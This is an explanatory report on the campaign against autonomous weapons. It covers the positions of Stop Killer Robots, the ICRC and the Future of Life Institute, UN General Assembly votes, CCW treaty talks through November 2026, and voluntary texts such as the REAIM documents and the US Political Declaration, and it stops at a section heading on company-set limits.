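# Campaigners against autonomous weapons and the view that militaries are the main AI misuse risk

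## Who are the campaigners, and why do they point at militaries?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since 2013, Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, has pressed governments for a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, asks for much the same treaty. So do the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres. Governments have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, but they have not yet agreed on binding rules.

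The groups campaigning against autonomous weapons make different claims, and most are narrower than the claim that, of everyone who might do serious harm with AI, armed forces are the biggest worry. Observers often reduce the campaign to that broader claim.

### The weapons and the rules

An autonomous weapon system uses sensors to detect things like heat, shape or speed, and strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the person who switched it on does not choose, and probably will not know, who or what triggers the strike, or exactly when and where it happens. A landmine meets this definition, so an autonomous weapon does not need AI. A more typical example is the close-in weapon system, an automatic gun that protects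 a warship by shooting down incoming missiles. The crew turns it on and can call off its fire, but nobody has to approve each shot.

A decision-support system gives information or a recommendation to a human, who decides whether to attack. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, give the example of "Where's Daddy?", an Israeli system that reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person has reached a given place. The system doesn't fire anything, so wrong phone data lead to harm only if a person believes the alert and acts on it, whereas the ship's gun will shoot at an aircraft it has misidentified unless someone stops it.

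The line between systems that decide for themselves and systems that support a human's decision can blur. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages by itself, so the same hardware can fall on either side depending on a setting. People also tend to trust automated outputs over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a person using a decision-support system can become a "passive approver".

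International humanitarian law, the law of war, binds the users of both. It requires them to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects (distinction), to refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military gain (proportionality), and to take precautions to spare civilians. The ICRC holds that humans have to make these judgements for the specific circumstances of an attack. On that view, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon system must judge in advance every strike it could make, across the whole area and period in which it is active. This is manageable for a gun that fires at missiles on the open sea. It is much harder when the targets are people, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded, and so gain legal protection, between the weapon's activation and its strike.

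Campaigners add their own standard, meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand, limit and answer for each use of force. Stop Killer Robots wants users to know how the weapon works and the specific setting in which they will use it, since otherwise they cannot predict its effects or make "real moral and legal judgements". The standard requires more than legality. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition complained that the Geneva talks had come to focus on compliance with international law, at the risk of downplaying control.

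### What the coalition and the Red Cross ask for

Non-governmental organisations formed Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly in April 2013. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder, coordinated it until 2021. Twelve organisations now sit on its steering committee, among them Amnesty International, Privacy International and the Dutch peace group PAX. Several of them campaigned for earlier weapons bans. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, Human Rights Watch chairs the campaign behind the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and helped to win a ban on blinding lasers in 1995. Stop Killer Robots took its approach from those efforts, which singled out a class of weapon and got states to outlaw it by treaty. The coalition had 180 member organisations in July 2022 and now has more than 300, in over 75 countries.

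Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that takes a two-tier approach, banning some autonomous weapon systems outright and restricting the rest. One ban would cover weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, for example because nobody can limit where or for how long they operate, or because their mission can change under way without a person's approval. The other would cover every autonomous weapon system that targets people, "even when used with human control". Those who design and use any other system would be legally required to keep it under meaningful human control.

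Since May 2021, the ICRC has asked for a similar pair of bans, on systems whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on systems that apply force to people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the type of target (objects that are military by nature, such as enemy radars), on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situation (no civilians present). It also proposes a human supervisor who can step in and switch the weapon off. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026), the ICRC told diplomats that the "aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons".

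These restrictions are close to what armed forces mostly do already. By the ICRC's own account, militaries typically use such systems against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching. The ICRC is alarmed by the trend toward AI in targeting, swarms, and drones that loiter over an area and attack a widening range of targets. The restrictions would largely turn today's more careful practices into law before they lapse.

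The ban on targeting people is the more ambitious demand, and as of August 2026 the draft text in Geneva did not contain it. The ICRC defends it on ethical grounds and as a protection for civilians and for soldiers who are out of the fight. The Stop Killer Robots coalition's *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) starts from a moral objection to letting "sensors and software" determine who lives and who dies, then adds legal and practical concerns. The moral objection would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier, so evidence about accuracy cannot settle the matter for the coalition.

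### The Future of Life Institute's separate route

The Future of Life Institute came to the subject from AI research rather than disarmament. On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter that the institute had helped to organise. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 others among the early signatories; the total has since reached 34,378. The letter, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), predicted that autonomous weapons, which need no costly or rare materials, would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories had in mind armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit set criteria, and expressly excluded cruise missiles and drones piloted by humans. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous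 weapons beyond meaningful human control".

When leaders of robotics and AI companies made their own appeal in August 2017, Russell warned of "vast swarms of lethal microdrones" in a statement to the Future of Life Institute (2017). Three months later, he and the institute released "Slaughterbots", a film of about eight minutes. In the film, a technology executive presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and carry a small explosive charge, and boasts that a $25 million order can kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of Congress and student activists. The film drew over two million views and was screened for CCW delegates in Geneva the month it was released. Experts disagree about how realistic it is.

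A pledge followed in 2018, whose signatories promised not to take part in or support making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2018). So far 5,218 people and organisations have signed. Since then the Future of Life Institute has moved towards conventional lobbying. It runs a database of weapons in development and on sale, publishes a guide for diplomats, and now backs the same two-tier design as the ICRC, according to its *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations.

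The institute mainly fears the scale of killing that autonomous weapons would allow, because one person could launch thousands of drones, whereas deaths from rifles rise roughly with the number of people shooting. It puts the cost at roughly $400 per death, assuming that a drone costs $100, half of all drones fail, and delivery doubles the cost. At that rate, $40 million would pay for 100,000 deaths. The drone price is a guess about future mass production and the failure rate is a guess about defences, but the figures explain why Jones (2020), in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, called small, cheap drones of this kind a new category of weapon of mass destruction. Jones also argued that if states cannot avoid an arms race over autonomous weapons, they are unlikely to avoid one over far more powerful AI, a concern that the disarmament groups do not stress.

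Stop Killer Robots and the institute both mention cheap mass production and both call it wrong to delegate killing to a machine, but they differ in emphasis. For Stop Killer Robots, turning people into data and attacking them on that basis is "the ultimate form of digital dehumanisation", even if it happens only once. The coalition would therefore object just as much to a drone that hit only its intended victims as to a less accurate one. The institute would worry more about the accurate drone, because its owner could target one ethnic group or one party's supporters.

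### The argument, step by step

Campaigners argue against leaving the matter to armies, first because armies have both the motive and the means to develop autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun explain that autonomy in weapons offers reach, persistence and speed: a drone that needs no radio link keeps working where the enemy jams signals, and commanders can send it where they would not send people. An essay in The Nation adds that armed forces like to fight without risking their own soldiers, which lowers the threshold for using force. As for means, Stop Killer Robots (2025) told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee of growing private investment and new partnerships between defence and technology companies.

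Armed forces can also legally attack military targets, whereas a gang that kills with a drone commits murder. Apart from the rules on mines, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapon systems. The ICRC insists that armed forces have less freedom than this suggests, since existing law already forbids any weapon that a user cannot direct at a specific military objective. It still wants explicit rules so that armies and developers know what is allowed.

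Jones described how speed then reduces human control. Once both sides field systems that react faster than people can, little time remains for anyone to stop an escalation, and each side has a reason to make its weapons behave unpredictably so that the enemy's cannot counter them. Stop Killer Robots makes a broader point about the "quest for speed". The systems it cited to the UN, in Gaza, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen, were decision-support systems, but its proposed treaty covers weapons that apply force based on sensor readings, without an immediate human command. The treaty would therefore appear not to cover an army in which a hurried officer approves target after target from a machine-made list.

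Another concern is who answers for mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that fully autonomous weapons would create a gap in accountability, because the operator did not pick the victim, the programmer did not know the battlefield, and no court can punish a machine. The ICRC holds that humans remain accountable for every attack and cannot pass that duty to a machine. The two positions are compatible in practice. The commander may be responsible in law, but a prosecutor would usually have to show that the commander could have foreseen what the weapon did, which is hard when the system is opaque.

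The argument ends with the weapons spreading to non-state actors, meaning people or groups who act without a state's authority. The signatories of the 2015 letter wrote that once a major military power pushes ahead, an arms race is "virtually inevitable", and that it is then a matter of time before the weapons reach the black market, terrorists and warlords. Stop Killer Robots warns that non-state actors and individuals could acquire them, and the ICRC expects unlawful use "including by non-state armed groups and criminal organizations".

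This is the weakest step in the argument. Jones stressed that small autonomous weapons need no sophisticated supply chain. If so, a terrorist group might build its own without waiting for an army's surplus. The letter implies that armies would still make the difference by producing far more of these weapons than workshops could, until they were as common as assault rifles. That may well be right, but it depends on how armed groups obtain their drones, and neither the letter nor Jones offered evidence on that.

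### Who puts militaries first?

The 2015 letter comes closest to ranking militaries above other misusers of AI. Its signatories said the "key question for humanity today" was whether to start an AI arms race or prevent one, and that major military powers would start it. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, likewise gave preventing an arms race as the biggest reason for a ban, beyond the moral objections.

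The Future of Life Institute has not held to that ranking. In its 2020 position, Jones recognised "many acceptable and beneficial uses of AI in the military", including missile defence and support for human decisions. Jones called it "perhaps most concerning" that producing the weapons would not need the resources of a leading military power. The institute's largest campaigns since then have had other targets. Its 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the letter on weapons.

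Stop Killer Robots opposes automated killing "in warfare, policing, border control and other circumstances", whoever does it. It does not rank armies against other misusers, such as criminals who use AI to break into hospitals. Human Rights Watch shares its treaty demands and likewise argues from both human rights and the law of war.

The ICRC speaks about armies because its mandate is armed conflict. Its *Frequently asked questions* lists three military uses of AI that worry the organisation: autonomous weapon systems, decision-support systems and cyber operations. It does not compare them with civilian misuse. The ICRC also does not treat military AI as bad in itself, and has told the UN that decision-support systems "may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm" if armed forces design and use them properly.

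## What have UN votes and treaty talks produced?

Since 2023, the UN General Assembly has passed three resolutions on autonomous weapons, and a drafting group in Geneva has agreed on a report. In the General Assembly, every UN member has a vote and a majority is enough, but resolutions on weapons are not binding. States have also worked through the CCW in Geneva, which can add protocols, treaties attached to the main one that bind the states that join them. It has five so far, and the ICRC often cites the one on blinding lasers, which banned the weapon before armies used it widely. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a protocol, even one it never meant to join.

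### The votes in New York

A resolution on weapons goes through two votes. The First Committee, on which every UN member sits, votes on it in October or November, and the full Assembly then votes in plenary, usually in December. The totals differ partly because delegations miss votes. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that in 2024, Botswana, Grenada and three other countries voted yes in plenary, raising the number of yes votes from 161 in committee to 166.

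| Resolution | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Plenary (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 text | 163 in favour | – |

The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views and report on them. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York for 2025, the first to include all states, as Stop Killer Robots noted in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The resolution also urged the CCW to finish its work early, preferably by the end of 2025. The UN General Assembly's next resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), called on CCW parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations". It noted but did not endorse Guterres's call for a two-tier treaty.

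None of these three texts opened treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2024) blamed states that had worked to keep formal negotiations out of the Assembly that year.

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 texts but against the 2025 one. India voted against the 2023 text, and China and Israel abstained on it. The arguments have changed little since that first debate. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Egypt, which voted in favour, argued that an algorithm must not have full control of decisions to kill. An opponent, according to the same document, told the committee before the vote that the resolution would only divide states, which should faithfully apply existing law and leave the subject to the CCW.

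The resolutions asked for reports, meetings and further drafting, so countries could vote for them without agreeing to give up any weapon. The United States voted yes twice while opposing a treaty. The 163 votes for the latest text in committee on 29 October 2026 show that most governments want the UN to deal with the subject.

### Three years of drafting in Geneva

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties, has done the detailed drafting. In 2023, the parties told it to write, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration, so states that want binding rules could work on the same text as states that reject them. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, put forward a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it during the talks. After 30 days of formal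 meetings over three years, the group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026.

The report's working definition depends on what a system "is capable of". An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), similarly described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, In den Bosch said that a system's intended purpose or main function makes no difference to whether it meets the definition. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to count even while its crew keeps it in manual mode.

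The definition can exclude a system sent against a particular enemy formation that the personnel planning the attack have themselves identified. It covers a system that works out which objects to strike when personnel have named only a class of targets, and so it includes the loitering drones that alarm the ICRC.

The report affirms that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and restricts systems that cannot comply with it. It requires people to exercise the control and judgement needed to comply. It also calls for legal reviews of weapons, measures to reduce risk at various stages of a system's life, and users who can understand the system's likely effects. Much of this repeats duties that states already have, but this is the first time all CCW parties have jointly spelled out what those duties mean for autonomous weapons.

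The text was stronger a week earlier. According to Human Rights Watch, states including Russia and the United States insisted on late changes that removed design and development, ethical considerations, and any mention of predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The changes also narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law, which leaves out human rights law. Removing design and development probably hurts the campaigners most, since the treaty they want would place duties on designers as well as users. The wording on control had already moved away from the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control". ThePrint reported that the draft in March used "context appropriate human judgment and control" instead.

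Some disputes were over a single verb. On 3 September, In den Bosch deleted a paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph, which covered manufacturing among other things, according to the United Nations' transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for moving forward.

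States also disagree about what they accepted. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations, that "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and that the text should not become the basis for a binding treaty. A week later, Austria argued that the text should become the basis for such a treaty. The report shows that Russia and the United States can accept a common definition and the principle of human control, though not necessarily as law.

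### The November conference

The CCW's Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on the subject, suggested 30 days over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed legally binding rules (Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

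Russia had set out its position at a preparatory meeting in September, which the United Nations transcribed as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, arguing that existing law already covers these weapons and that autonomy could reduce the harm they do. Russia wanted each state to choose its own form of human control and the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". China was less definite, supporting further development of rules within the CCW and asking for a mandate that everyone could accept.

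A state that dislikes the direction of the CCW talks can stall them over procedure. Reaching Critical Will (2025), a group that monitors disarmament talks, recalled that some governments had prevented substantial debate at past meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. It happened again in November. According to Chronicle.lu, Russian objections to the rules forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and delegates then spent hours of the last night on a few words. They finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

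The outcome gives the expert group until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. The parties have not decided whether it will be legally binding and left the group to make a recommendation, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 one, under which the group wrote only "elements" of an instrument. But the group works by consensus, so recommending a treaty in 2028 will require the consent of the governments that refused one in 2026.

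Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the deal a significant achievement. Nakamitsu conceded that it could also be seen as falling short, since Guterres had wanted a binding deal this year. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

Campaigners were harsher about the agreement to hold more talks. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a Geneva group that supports the treaty effort, spoke of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, objected that states had settled for talking "while these weapons enable atrocities", according to ABC News in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

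### How many states want a treaty?

News reports said that in November about 100 states wanted binding rules. The conference did not vote on this, and the figure probably comes from Stop Killer Robots, whose *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a midweek tally. The coalition's monitoring project, Automated Decision Research, compiles such tallies from governments' individual and joint statements, so a single speech on behalf of the African Group can add many countries.

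At some point, 130 states have expressed general support for a binding instrument. A smaller group of 76, including 70 CCW parties, has said that the Geneva draft is good enough to start negotiating from. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces how the group of 76 grew. Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025, and the total had reached 46 by the end of the year. Another 26 joined in March 2026 and four more in September.

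That is a majority of the convention's members, enough to decide the matter in any forum that voted. But these states endorsed versions of the text that predate the last round of cuts, although Human Rights Watch thinks even the final version is a sufficient basis. The majority also lacks most of the leading military powers. The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* that Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

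### Ways round the veto

Treaty supporters can seek negotiations before 2028 through Article 8 of the CCW. Any party can propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65 parties) agrees, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every state, including those outside the convention. In August, Stop Killer Robots recommended this route in case the November conference failed to agree on negotiations.

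On paper, the 70 parties already on record are enough to call a conference under Article 8. But the margin is thin, and a government that supports negotiations in principle may not want to force them on the United States and Russia. Brazil's joint statement in September, which 47 countries supported, referred to negotiations "within the CCW" and to working with all delegations towards consensus. The conference might also only postpone the veto. Article 8 provides for it to adopt protocols in the same manner as states adopted the convention itself, which they did by consensus in 1980, so opponents could attend and insist on the same rule.

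The General Assembly offers a simpler way around the need for consensus, because a majority there can both launch negotiations and adopt the resulting treaty. It did so with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the final negotiating conference. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would need a much more demanding resolution than those passed so far, and they would probably lose the support of some of the 163 states.

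A group of willing governments could instead negotiate a separate treaty outside the UN, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The Future of Life Institute urged states to leave the CCW on 21 November, the day the conference ended. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW.

The case for leaving the CCW starts with the record of the Geneva talks. Some states weakened the draft as the deadline for consensus approached, but gave no sign that they would join a treaty in return. Two more years of the same procedure could well end the same way, with more of these weapons in use by then. Outside the CCW, supporters could restore what they lost in September and take up the ban on targeting people.

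Defenders of the CCW reply that a treaty without the main military powers would limit countries such as Austria and New Zealand, which are unlikely to build these weapons anyway, while Russia and the United States carried on. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, which all opposed or abstained in the Assembly votes, have not joined the treaties on landmines or cluster munitions, and several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Britain, which wants to keep the talks in the CCW, argued in September that any future process must draw on military and technical expertise.

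This is a serious objection, but it assumes that the CCW can bring in the major powers that an outside treaty would lose. A CCW protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it. If Russia and the United States would stay out of a strong protocol anyway, the consensus rule gives them a say over everyone else's rules without committing them to anything. The CCW is the better forum only if both countries would join and obey a protocol that restrains them more than existing law does. Neither the September report nor the November mandate shows that they would.

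An outside treaty could affect countries that buy, host or supply parts for these weapons. How much it would change the conduct of states that refuse to join depends on how well earlier bans have worked. The threat to leave the current forum may be useful even if nobody carries it out. Russia, which has a veto there and so has good reason to prefer it, told the September meeting that taking the subject to another forum would be "counterproductive".

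## Do voluntary pledges and company terms restrain militaries?

During the treaty talks in Geneva, governments also endorsed several voluntary texts on military AI. These cover more than the proposed treaty would, including decision-support systems and even payroll software as well as weapons, but a state that ignores them breaks no law. AI companies have a different kind of leverage because they can attach conditions to a product that an army wants.

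### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring governments together with companies, academics and campaigners. Each of the three summits so far has ended with a document for states to endorse.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | more than 60 | yes | yes |
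| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, later 45 | no | no |

The totals come mostly from the host governments. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), announced the first in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. The second comes from *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The 45 are the states listed in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Waldersee (2026), reporting for Reuters in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, counted 35 signatures among the 85 countries that attended in A Coruña.

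REAIM's Call to Action (2023) has 25 points, none of which contains the word "weapon". Many begin with "we recognise" or similar wording. Its closest approach to a promise about conduct is a statement that endorsers "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with AI. Endorsers also invite states to write national strategies, and warn that adopting AI too late may bring a military disadvantage while adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm. An army could accept all of this without changing its plans, which may be why both the United States and China signed. Human rights experts objected at the time that the text was not binding and did not address AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

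REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024) is more specific. Endorsers agree that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, that people must stay appropriately involved in the use of force, and that personnel should be able to understand and trace what an AI system produces. They name AI-enabled weapons and combat decision-support systems among the uses that deserve most attention. But endorsers "commit" only three times, each time to more discussion or to helping countries with less expertise, and they only "encourage" legal reviews. China still did not endorse it, as Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*.

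REAIM's A Coruña document, Pathways to Action, comes closest to a working manual. It recommends that armed forces carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, test each system for defined uses, train people before they operate it, keep records that investigators can audit, and set up a way to report incidents. It also says decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement. But its endorsers only "invite" states to take these steps, "as applicable". They ask armies to "consider" risk assessments before deployment and to share information where national security allows.

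Support fell as the documents became more concrete, and the added detail probably caused some of the decline. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Other attendees said tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitant to sign any joint text. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) adds that the organisers had planned the summit for 2025 and lost momentum when it was delayed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to hold themselves back while their adversaries move ahead. A non-binding text does little to solve that problem, because no government can count on the others to keep to it.

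### The Political Declaration and the Pentagon's own directive

The United States presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the Hague summit. Eight months later, it had still not announced any endorsers, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in a law journal. American diplomats then negotiated a revised version and released it in November 2023. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, put the number of endorsing states at 47 later that month. By March 2024 the number had reached 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), but China was not among them.

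Two Pentagon advisers reprinted the revised text with a commentary, Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It has ten measures, all phrased as things that states "should" do:

- take steps such as legal reviews to make sure that they use military AI lawfully;
- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications", including weapons;
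- give each system a well-defined use, and test it rigorously for that use throughout its life;
- train users to understand a system's limits and to resist automation bias;
- put safeguards in place against failures, for example the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves.

States that endorse the Declaration promise to implement its measures and to release "appropriate information" about how they do so. They should keep the design and data of their systems open to audit, but only by their own defence personnel. Steene and Jenks stress that the Declaration adds nothing to any state's legal obligations.

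Between February and November, the negotiators changed the substance of the text as well as its wording. Under the February version, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, states were to design military AI so that they could disengage or deactivate a system that showed unintended behaviour. In the November version, switching a system off became one example of an appropriate safeguard. But that version also added a warning about automation bias and a demand that developers' methods be transparent to defence personnel as well as auditable.

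The biggest loss was the February draft's call for states to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, explains that many of the prospective signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to rules for them. The Seoul Blueprint included almost the same sentence but added "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", apparently to meet their objection. States dropped the sentence again in A Coruña, where they also did not adopt an expert commission's proposal for a binding agreement on the subject.

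Nuclear-armed states have been more willing to declare that humans will stay in control of their nuclear weapons than to accept that demand from others. The United States, Britain and France have jointly made this declaration, but all three voted against a General Assembly resolution in December 2025 that demanded human control over nuclear command systems. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

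Most of the Declaration restates existing American policy, in particular Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and updated it on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the Hague summit. The directive does not ban autonomous weapon systems but, with specified exceptions, requires senior officials to review them before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. Steene and Jenks cite these reviews as an example of the senior oversight the Declaration recommends.

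The directive is a stronger restraint on American forces than the Declaration, because it is an order with fixed checkpoints that Pentagon staff have to follow. But the Pentagon also wrote the directive, grants exceptions to it and can amend it. In the Declaration, the United States asked other countries to adopt principles it had already chosen for itself, and accepted no new limit.

There is little sign that the United States still promotes the Declaration. In their *Explanation of vote* at the UN in late 2025, American diplomats called their country's record on military AI the "gold standard" and cited the Pentagon's weapons policy and ethical principles, but did not mention the Declaration.

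### What soft rules can do

Supporters of non-binding rules argue that they reach countries that would never sign a treaty, and that shared habits can later become law. In CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the Declaration's contents "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to" and thought they could offer a practical path towards binding rules. Endorsers did start to build shared habits. In March 2024, delegates from 60 countries met and planned three working groups. Austria, one of the chairs, also wants a binding protocol, so a country can evidently work on both.

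Soft rules also have the advantage of covering more cases. The Declaration asks for training to keep officers from passively approving targets on a machine-made list, so at least on paper it covers a case that the proposed treaty does not.

The campaigners reply that a text without duties, bans or enforcement restrains nobody, and may do harm by giving governments something to point to instead of a treaty. A Stop Killer Robots official called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The Arms Control Association was milder. Its *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) described the Declaration as a positive signal but an inadequate response. Even Depp, who supports the Declaration, warned that talking only to countries that already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm".

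The United States' votes on a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain are a good test of both positions. The Netherlands and South Korea wrote the resolution to take the ideas of the REAIM summits to every UN member. It is separate from the resolutions on autonomous weapons and milder than them. *UN Backs Artificial Intelligence For Army* (Bos, 2024) reported that 165 countries, including the United States, supported it in committee in November 2024. The 2025 version urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged three days of informal talks. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. This time the United States voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

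The American delegation said that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared that the resolution would start the world down a path to "centralized control" over a critical technology and over American troops. This fear seems exaggerated, since the resolution called for only three days of informal talks. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) linked the vote to President Trump's aim of global dominance in AI.

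The US delegation said it welcomed engagement with other nations outside the UN, but the United States did not endorse the document from the A Coruña summit, which was held outside the UN three months later. It also did not attend the informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants discussed options from a voluntary pledge to a binding ban on AI in targeting, that Russia adamantly opposed anything binding, and that participants largely agreed only on the value of further talks. The UN has since adopted the resolution for a third year, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), a South Korean government report.

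This record counts against the claim that soft rules bring in the reluctant powers. The United States joined while its government already favoured the rules, and stayed for about two years. To leave, it only had to vote differently and not sign a document, whereas a country that quits the Mine Ban Treaty has to give six months' notice and explain its reasons. China's record is not much better. In 2023 it recommended working through the UN, the one place where the United States now refuses to discuss the subject, so it is hard to name a forum that would suit both.

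The episode does not help the campaigners' case much either. A government that objects to three days of informal talks would hardly have joined a treaty. The vote also shows little about how American forces behave, since the resolution placed no limits on them and the delegation that voted against it still cited the Pentagon's weapons policy with pride.

It is much harder to find out whether soft rules have changed what any army does. The Declaration leaves each state to decide what information to release, and only the state's own staff can audit its systems. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an army reformed its testing because of the Declaration, would have tested anyway, or signed and did nothing. The defenders' case depends on practice that they have no good way to demonstrate.

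### When a company sets the limits

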